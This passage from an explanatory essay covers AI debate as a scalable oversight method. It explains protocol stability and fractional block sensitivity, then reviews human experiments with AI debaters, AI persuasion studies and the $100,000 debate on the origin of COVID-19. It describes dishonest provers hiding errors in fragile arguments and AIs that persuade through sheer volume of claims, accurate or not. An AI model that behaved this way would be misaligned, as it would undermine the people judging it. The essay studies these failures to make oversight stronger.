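But an honest Alice earns almost nothing either. If all 100 sub-claims are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates and again be off by one point on whichever sub-claim she picks, even though his verdict on the main claim is completely wrong. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the main verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and every probability distribution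 over the answers.

A chain of 100 sub-claims is only 100-stable. But for the claim that a majority of studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 if two-thirds of them do. If Bob wrongly rejects this claim outright, he must be off by at least 25 points on some study, and Alice can point to it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error in a corrected version dated July 2026.

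If the argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to gain. The guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, so she might get away with lying about one important policy. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and the bound on the size of his strategy grows eightfold with each sub-claim added to a step. With 99 studies in one step, that factor alone exceeds 10⁸⁹, so the method suits arguments that split into a few sub-claims at a time.

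### Checking a claim that most papers support

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol whose guarantee covers every individual claim. In the paper's main example, an AI system, Alice, has done some social-science research, and the debate is about whether one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. With 99 papers, the debate goes as follows.

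1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
2. She makes one sub-claim for each paper, that it is correct and supports the assumption, and answers each with "yes" or "no". The agreed rule for combining the answers, called the aggregator, has to give the verdict she stated, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to wrong answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
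4. Otherwise Bob draws one of her answers at random, and she has to defend it by breaking it into smaller sub-claims in the same way.
5. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches that judgement.

Suppose Alice answers "yes" for 66 papers. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at least 17 of those answers are wrong. If Bob draws one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a wrong answer. Ten draws would catch her about 95% of the time. If she answers "yes" for only 50 papers, a single wrong answer can make the claim false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule this out. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is this fragile.

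Anybody with dice could play Bob's part in this example, because he doesn't need to know which papers are wrong or be good at reading papers. His part is much like that of the auditors who drew ballots in Merced, and the 17 papers correspond to the winner's lead in an election.

Alice's part is harder, because the protocol assumes that an honest Alice answers every sub-claim correctly. Suppose she mistakenly answers "yes" for three of the 66 papers. The other 63 are still a majority, so her claim is true, but ten draws would include at least one of her mistakes 37% of the time. A more forgiving rule could compare the share of wrong answers in the sample with the 26% that would have to be wrong for her claim to be false.

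### Fractional block sensitivity

The limit in step 3 applies to a number called fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn the main verdict without being noticed. Let f be the aggregator and z the list of Alice's answers. A sensitive block is a set of answers B such that reversing all of them changes the verdict f(z). Each sensitive block gets a weight w(B) of zero or more, and the fractional block sensitivity is the result of this linear program:

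maximise the sum of all w(B), such that for every answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

With 66 "yes" answers out of 99, the smallest sensitive blocks are the sets of 17 "yes" answers. Each "yes" answer belongs to 17/66 of these blocks, so if the blocks all have equal weight, their total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with exact fractions of the papers and get 4. Only three such blocks fit without overlapping. The measure is called "fractional" because overlapping blocks can count in part.

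Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each answer i a number t(i) of zero or more:

minimise the sum of all t(i), such that the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

For the 66 papers, the weight t(i) is 1/17 for each "yes" answer and 0 for each "no" answer. Bob draws each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. This method works for any aggregator. If Alice's verdict is false, correcting all of her wrong answers would change it, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the total weight is at most the agreed limit ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

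Bob sometimes does better by checking some pieces of evidence more often than others. Suppose the job-training claim requires support from a large trial and at least two of three smaller studies, and Alice answers "yes" to all four. The trial alone is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of small studies. The best solution gives a weight of 1 to the trial and 1/2 to each small study, for a total of 2.5. Bob divides each weight by this total, so he checks the trial 40% of the time and each small study 20% of the time. If the claim is false, he has at least a 40% chance of finding an error. If he chose evenly among the four, he would find an error in the trial only 25% of the time.

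At every further level, a false sub-claim leads to another false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/4³ = 1/64, and 191 repetitions would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims.

### Arguments in which every link must hold

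| Aggregator for 99 sub-claims | Alice's answers | Wrong answers needed to overturn the verdict | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 yes | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority | 66 yes, 33 no | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 55 yes, 44 no | 6 | 9.2 |
| Majority | 50 yes, 49 no | 1 | 50 |
| All must hold | 99 yes | 1 | 99 |
| All must hold | 98 yes, 1 no | 1 | 1 |

A chain in which every link must hold is the worst case. Setting every t(i) to 1 always satisfies the conditions of the dual program, so the sensitivity cannot exceed the number of sub-claims. If Alice says the chain is sound, each answer is a sensitive block by itself, so every t(i) must be at least 1 and the sensitivity reaches that limit, which is 99 here. Over three levels, random checking would catch a single hidden error only once in 970,299 attempts, so Bob might as well check everything. If Alice says the chain fails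 at one particular link, Bob only has to check that link.

Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of fragile arguments whose steps all rely on fuzzy judgement. A chain of ten independent steps that are each 95% certain gives only 60% confidence in the conclusion. Confidence falls much less when each step is almost certain, as in a mathematical derivation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could use machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the uncertain ones.

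Many real arguments combine chains of links with pools of studies. A claim might need three links, each supported by 66 of 99 studies. The sensitivities of these two levels multiply to about 12, although the argument uses 297 studies. But a study is often a chain too, because its data, analysis and interpretation all have to be right. If ten things have to be right in each study, this third level multiplies the sensitivity by ten.

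### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't help much

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. This holds even if Bob is honest and the checker has Alice's whole argument and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step of a true argument with d levels, and all the final questions are different. Then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a false version of the argument whose probability of being accepted differs from that of the true one by at most m/ρᵈ.

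For example, suppose a checker reads two of the 66 papers. However it chooses them, some set of 17 papers receives at most 17/66 of its readings on average, so it reads any of those 17 with probability at most 52%. If those 17 are the papers that are wrong, then at least 48% of the time the checker sees exactly what it would have seen if the claim were true. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements. The protocol's 191 repetitions are about three times as many, so it could be improved by at most a constant factor.

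The proof treats human judgement as a black box. Single-prover proofs for PSPACE need that judgement as a written formula, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could produce one. Some public decisions, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit, do follow a written formula, so the limit wouldn't apply to them. The limit also doesn't apply to an informed accuser, such as a whistleblower who knows that one of Alice's 50 papers used invented data.

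### Who chooses the rule?

The protocol assumes that all parties accept the aggregator at the start, and that correct answers to the sub-claims always produce the correct verdict on the main claim. Both assumptions are doubtful when the aggregator is a majority vote among published papers. Suppose 20 of the 99 papers are randomised trials, and only 8 of those support the claim. Somebody who trusts only randomised trials will reject the claim, even if they agree with Alice about what each paper shows.

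The parties could make the rule a sub-claim, so that Alice must defend both the majority and the use of majority rule. This raises the sensitivity only from 3.9 to 4.9, because Bob can challenge the rule in about a fifth of the debates. But those debates then end with a person deciding whether majority rule is appropriate, which is what the parties disagree about. Alice can avoid the dispute only if her claim passes under every rule the parties favour.

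Someone also has to decide which papers belong on the list. If there are 150 papers and Alice leaves out 51 that disagree with her, the 66 that support her are less than half of the total, but every paper Bob draws from her list will still pass. For the aggregator to reject an incomplete list, as it is supposed to, the judge needs a trustworthy index of the literature, just as a ballot audit needs a manifest.

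### Shared flaws and missing studies

The papers can depend on one another even when sensitivity is low. Suppose 40 of the 66 supporting papers use the same badly flawed household survey. If the judge can recognise the flaw, Alice is easier to catch than before, because 61% of her "yes" answers are wrong. If the judge can't recognise it, every check passes, because in the theorem the judge's answers are correct by definition.

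Dividing the claim by source can help. If Alice has to defend the survey as one sub-claim worth 40 votes, and the other 26 papers separately, the sensitivity falls from 3.9 to 2.5, and Bob checks the survey in about 40% of the debates. The sensitivity falls even though so much depends on one sub-claim, because fractional block sensitivity measures how well an error can be hidden, and Bob knows to look at the survey. However, Alice divides up the claim, and she has no reason to point out that her papers share a source.

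Publication bias is harder to detect, because all the published papers may be sound. Suppose 66 of 297 studies supported the claim and 231 didn't. If journals published all the supporting studies and one in seven of the others, 66 of the 99 published papers would support the claim, although only 22% of the studies did. Checking the published papers can't reveal the bias. A registry that records studies before their results are known would give Bob a better list to draw from.

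### Close calls

If n of the 99 papers support the assumption, and n is at least 50, the sensitivity is n/(n − 49). With a limit of 4, Alice therefore needs at least 66 supporting papers, so the protocol in effect replaces majority rule with a two-thirds rule. She likewise needs at least 66 papers on the other side to establish the opposite claim. If between 34 and 65 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice can establish neither that most papers support it nor that most don't. Many contested policy questions probably fall in that range. Losing because of high sensitivity is not evidence that a claim is false, so a debate should report such losses separately from those where Alice is caught in an error.

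A higher limit narrows the range but requires more checking. With a limit of 10, Alice needs only 55 papers, but over three levels the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000. She may also be able to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, since she needs only one. For example, if 52 of 99 small studies find an effect, pooling their data might show it clearly. But pooling is a different aggregator, and the parties would have to agree on how to do it before they see which side it favours.

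## What happened when debate was tried on contested factual claims

Every debate protocol ends with a person's judgment, and most of the theorems assume that the person judges correctly. How often people do has to be measured, especially when they already hold strong views on the subject. Researchers have tested this with hundreds of online participants, and an entrepreneur and a programmer each staked $100,000 on a debate about the origin of COVID-19.

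### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, on questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The claims came from an existing dataset, in which experts had labelled each claim after checking it against journal articles. Of the 68 judges recruited online, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views.

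A judge first answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence rating, then went through three rounds of argument and answered again. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question both. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The models could cite reference sources in both conditions. Each condition had 448 sessions.

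| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, although 1.8 points of that gap were there from the start. The final gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2) for the sceptics.

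The paper's abstract misleadingly presents 15.2 and 4.7 as gains in accuracy from debate. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points, whereas the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

The sceptics also started only about 2 points below the mainstream judges, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic barely predicted whether they would judge these claims correctly. That makes the experiment a weak test of whether debate can correct a firmly held false belief. The judges who began more than 70% confident in a wrong answer are better evidence. A third of them switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a single adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

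### How bad is a single adviser?

Consultancy did badly because the judges could not tell when the adviser was wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that a correct adviser raised the judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, while an incorrect one lowered it from 61% to 37%. In proof-system terms, consultancy has decent completeness but very poor soundness, since judges accepted 63% of the false positions advisers argued for.

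The advantage of debate therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would be 79% accurate, compared with 70% with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate makes more sense when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, or when the adviser has a reason to lie.

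*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by not forcing the single adviser to defend false answers. It compares debate with an adviser who has no critic, which is closer to how people use AI systems.

Judges' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but they were still poor. Rahman and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said "50%" would have scored 0.25, so the ratings were only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

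This experiment met several of the theory's conditions. Experts had already agreed on the answer to each question, the debaters were equally able, and one of them always defended the truth. The judges were still wrong 30% of the time. But the debates were ordinary arguments that nobody narrowed down to a single step the judge could check, so the theorems don't guarantee a lower error rate.

### A similar experiment with a newer model

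In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They recruited 507 people and used ten topics in science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Each person then judged one debate about a specific claim that such a belief would make plausible. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was only about exploratory research.

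Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), which is consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 judges answering correctly. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain of 16 points points in the same direction as the COVID-19 experiment, but it is weaker evidence. If 92 people guessed by tossing coins, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 of them were right. Judges who start below 50% also tend to improve if they change their minds at random, and a comparison with the single-adviser group doesn't rule this out because that group started at 51%. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

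Combining several judges' answers helped. When small groups decided by majority vote, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight. Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This may be because people who talk before deciding can persuade each other of the same mistake.

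The results for AI judges were mixed. When judges were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this change was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate rarely corrected these judges, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this condition fell from 13% to 8%.

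When AI judges share errors, discussion can lead them to give up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven judges discuss each debate, with four told to believe one position and three the other. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas made the difference.

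Rahman and colleagues had been much more optimistic about AI judges. In their experiment, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, while the participants themselves reached 70.1%. For now, the two experiments together give little reason to replace human judges with AI ones on contested questions.

### When does debate help at all?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge information, and less well when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This would explain why most AI judges gained so little. They were already right about 85% of the time before hearing any arguments, presumably because the facts were in their training data.

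Earlier experiments, as Carro and colleagues summarise them, mostly fit this explanation. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study found that without hidden information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

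The successful cases are also those that most resemble checking an NP certificate. If the question is what a story says about a character, one debater can quote the sentence that settles it, and the judge only has to read it. The minimum-wage claim depends on whether Northland would have followed Eastland or Westland, which no quotation can settle, so these experiments are weak evidence that debate would help with it.

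A good certificate does not help if the judge misreads it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Somebody has to measure both error rates for each application. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect judge, but the rates are measured on claims with known answers and may not hold for claims that are still in dispute.

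### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

A judge can be swayed by how much a debater says as well as by how much of it is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that argued for it.

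The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the proposals and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by 21 pence.

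The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It was then as persuasive as the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

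Accuracy mattered much less, since inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation also barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Nobody varied the accuracy of the claims at random, so these are only correlations, but they count against any procedure that relies on the audience to notice falsehoods.

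None of these conversations had an opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent could point out the false claims, but might not have time to refute them all. If Alice makes 37 separate claims and Bob needs a full reply to refute each one, 36 are still unanswered after his first reply. A word limit helps, and Carro and colleagues used one of 100 words per turn.

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group. Debate assumes that the debaters are equally able, and that assumption would fail badly in a public dispute where only one side had such an AI.

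When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments by Rahman and by Carro recorded judges' answers only right after the debate, so we don't know whether those corrections lasted any longer.

### A $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

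In all the experiments on factual claims, the researchers had reference answers to score the judges against. Many important disputes have no reference answer. A good example is the debate between Saar Wilf and Peter Miller about the origin of COVID-19, which Scott Alexander describes at length in *Practically-A-Book Review* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by calculation. It starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another, then multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted, although the money was a large part of his savings.

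They agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Agreeing on judges is not easy. Wilf had arranged a similar debate about vaccines with the businessman Steve Kirsch, and a year later they were still arguing about who should judge it.

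The debate took place in three long video sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. Miller argued that the virus came from animals at the Huanan seafood market. The first confirmed patient was a vendor there, half of the first 40 patients had links to the market, and it sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Wilf pointed out that the pandemic began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. That laboratory had taken part in a 2018 grant proposal to give bat viruses a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus infect human airways. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, unlike its known close relatives.

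On individual points, the debate often worked much as it should in theory. Wilf cited 92 possible cases from before the market outbreak. Miller replied that World Health Organization (WHO) investigators had picked out these patients for further review, and that all of them were rejected in that review. A judge can check this without understanding virology. Alexander thought that Miller's evidence withstood questioning and that most of Wilf's didn't.

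Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin. The debate also changed viewers' minds. A prediction market on the result started at 70% for the laboratory side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. Alexander's confidence in a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%.

### The same fact with different probabilities

Both sides agreed that the first confirmed cases were at the market, but they disagreed about what this proved. Miller argued that about 1 in 10,000 Wuhan residents worked there, so a virus that leaked from a laboratory and surfaced somewhere at random would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surfacing at the market.

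Wilf replied that the market was more likely than most places to have an outbreak because it was crowded, badly ventilated and full of cold, wet surfaces. Later in the pandemic, when China had almost no cases, several new outbreaks were first noticed at seafood markets, including a large one in Beijing. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Alexander objected that investigators had traced most of those outbreaks to imported frozen food or to infected workers from abroad, neither of which would explain the first outbreak in Wuhan.

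Wilf also argued that a natural outbreak could easily have begun elsewhere, such as at a restaurant, and he put the chance of it starting at this market at under 3%. The strength of the market evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of an outbreak appearing there if it was natural and the chance if it came from a leak. If a natural outbreak was certain to start at the market and a leak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of surfacing there, the evidence multiplies the odds of a natural origin by 10,000. With Wilf's figures of 3% for a natural outbreak and 1% for a leak, it multiplies them by 3. These numbers are part of each person's world model, and nobody can tell from the list of patients which are right.

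Astral Codex Ten compared the factors that the participants and two observers, Alexander and Daniel Filan, gave to each piece of evidence. The last column shows how their conclusions change if we replace only their factor for the market with Wilf's.

| Person | Factor by which the market cases favour a natural origin | Final odds | Final odds with Wilf's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 2 | 533 to 1 for a leak | 533 to 1 for a leak |
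| Stansifer (judge) | 2,000 | 1,302 to 1 for natural origin | 1.3 to 1 for natural origin |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 1,000 | 285 to 1 for natural origin | 1.8 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | 500 | 17 to 1 for natural origin | 15 to 1 for a leak |
| Filan | 333 | 25 to 1 for natural origin | 6.6 to 1 for a leak |

Changing one number would reverse three of the four verdicts for a natural origin and bring the fourth close to even. Wilf's own odds would likewise become about 2 to 1 for a natural origin if he used Stansifer's factor. The argument is therefore extremely fragile for the purposes of random checking.

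The table omits Miller's final odds because he didn't mean them seriously. During the debate he multiplied about twenty factors to get odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* explains that he was mocking Wilf, who had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favor of one as an example of a calculation that didn't allow for human error.

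### Doubts about the calculation

The judges put little trust in their own figures. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation, and said he was not convinced that calculating was even an appropriate way to estimate the odds. He included the calculation because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren, who also reasoned through the question without numbers and reached the same answer, thought that numerical methods like these "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

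I.e. the numbers make it easy to see where two people disagree, as the table does, but don't make either of them right.

Wilf accepted that he had lost the bet but not that he was wrong. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that put the probability of a leak even higher. His main complaint was that the judges had taken Miller's 1 in 10,000 literally. He thought they should have allowed for the chance that the argument behind such an extreme number was mistaken. If there is a 5% chance that Miller's reasoning about the market is wrong, and a leak would have had a 10% chance of surfacing there if it is, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 1 in 200. That is about 50 times Miller's figure.

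Wilf said he had made this kind of allowance for his own evidence. He could have claimed that the furin cleavage site had a 1 in a million chance of arising naturally, but he used 1 in 20. In his view, the judges then compared his cautious number with Miller's extreme one and found Miller's evidence stronger.

The objection is good in principle, and Alexander agreed with part of it, but no rule determines how large the allowance should be. Always leaving a 5% chance of being wrong would prevent anyone from being very sure of anything, while choosing the allowance separately for each fact can produce almost any result. The judges also said that their verdicts didn't depend on the calculation.

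Wilf's other complaint was that Miller was better at debating. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone. Wilf now wants such debates to be in writing, with regular feedback from the judges. Alexander supported both changes but doubted they would have altered the result.

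This debate met some of the theory's conditions unusually well. Both sides badly wanted to win, and both had accepted the judges. But the debaters were not equally prepared, and they had no common model for turning the evidence into odds. Crucial evidence was also missing, and no debater, however skilled, could supply it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese authorities had the animals at the market killed without testing any raccoon dogs for the virus.

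No one has been able to check the verdict since. In January 2025, the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025, an expert group advising the WHO concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that it could not rule out a leak because China had not provided the information it had asked for. Because these bodies disagree, the two judges' verdict can't count as a success for debate in the way that a correct answer in an experiment does, though the disagreement doesn't show that the judges were wrong.

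### Kantrowitz's Science Court

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed using debate to settle the factual questions in public disputes, through an institution that people later called the Science Court. Advocates for each side would state their factual claims and cross-examine each other in public. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the arguments but had no stake in the dispute. They would rule only on the facts and leave policy decisions to elected officials.

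In 1976, a task force advising the US president recommended experimenting with a science court. A suitable dispute was already under way in Minnesota, where farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across their land. The governor, Rudy Perpich, offered to hold one. The power companies were willing to argue about the line's effects on health and safety, but the protesters also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met.

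The Science Court did not become a permanent institution. In the 1980s, Kantrowitz organised smaller exercises at universities, in which opposing experts questioned each other and looked for statements that both could accept. This format resembles an adversarial collaboration and needs no judge.

The theory of debate offers little help with the problem in Minnesota, because it assumes the parties have already agreed on a question. Kantrowitz wanted to separate facts from values, which is sensible if both sides think their disagreement is about facts. Wilf and Miller both thought this, so they needed only judges and a date. In Minnesota, a ruling that the line was safe would have answered the companies' question without addressing the farmers'.
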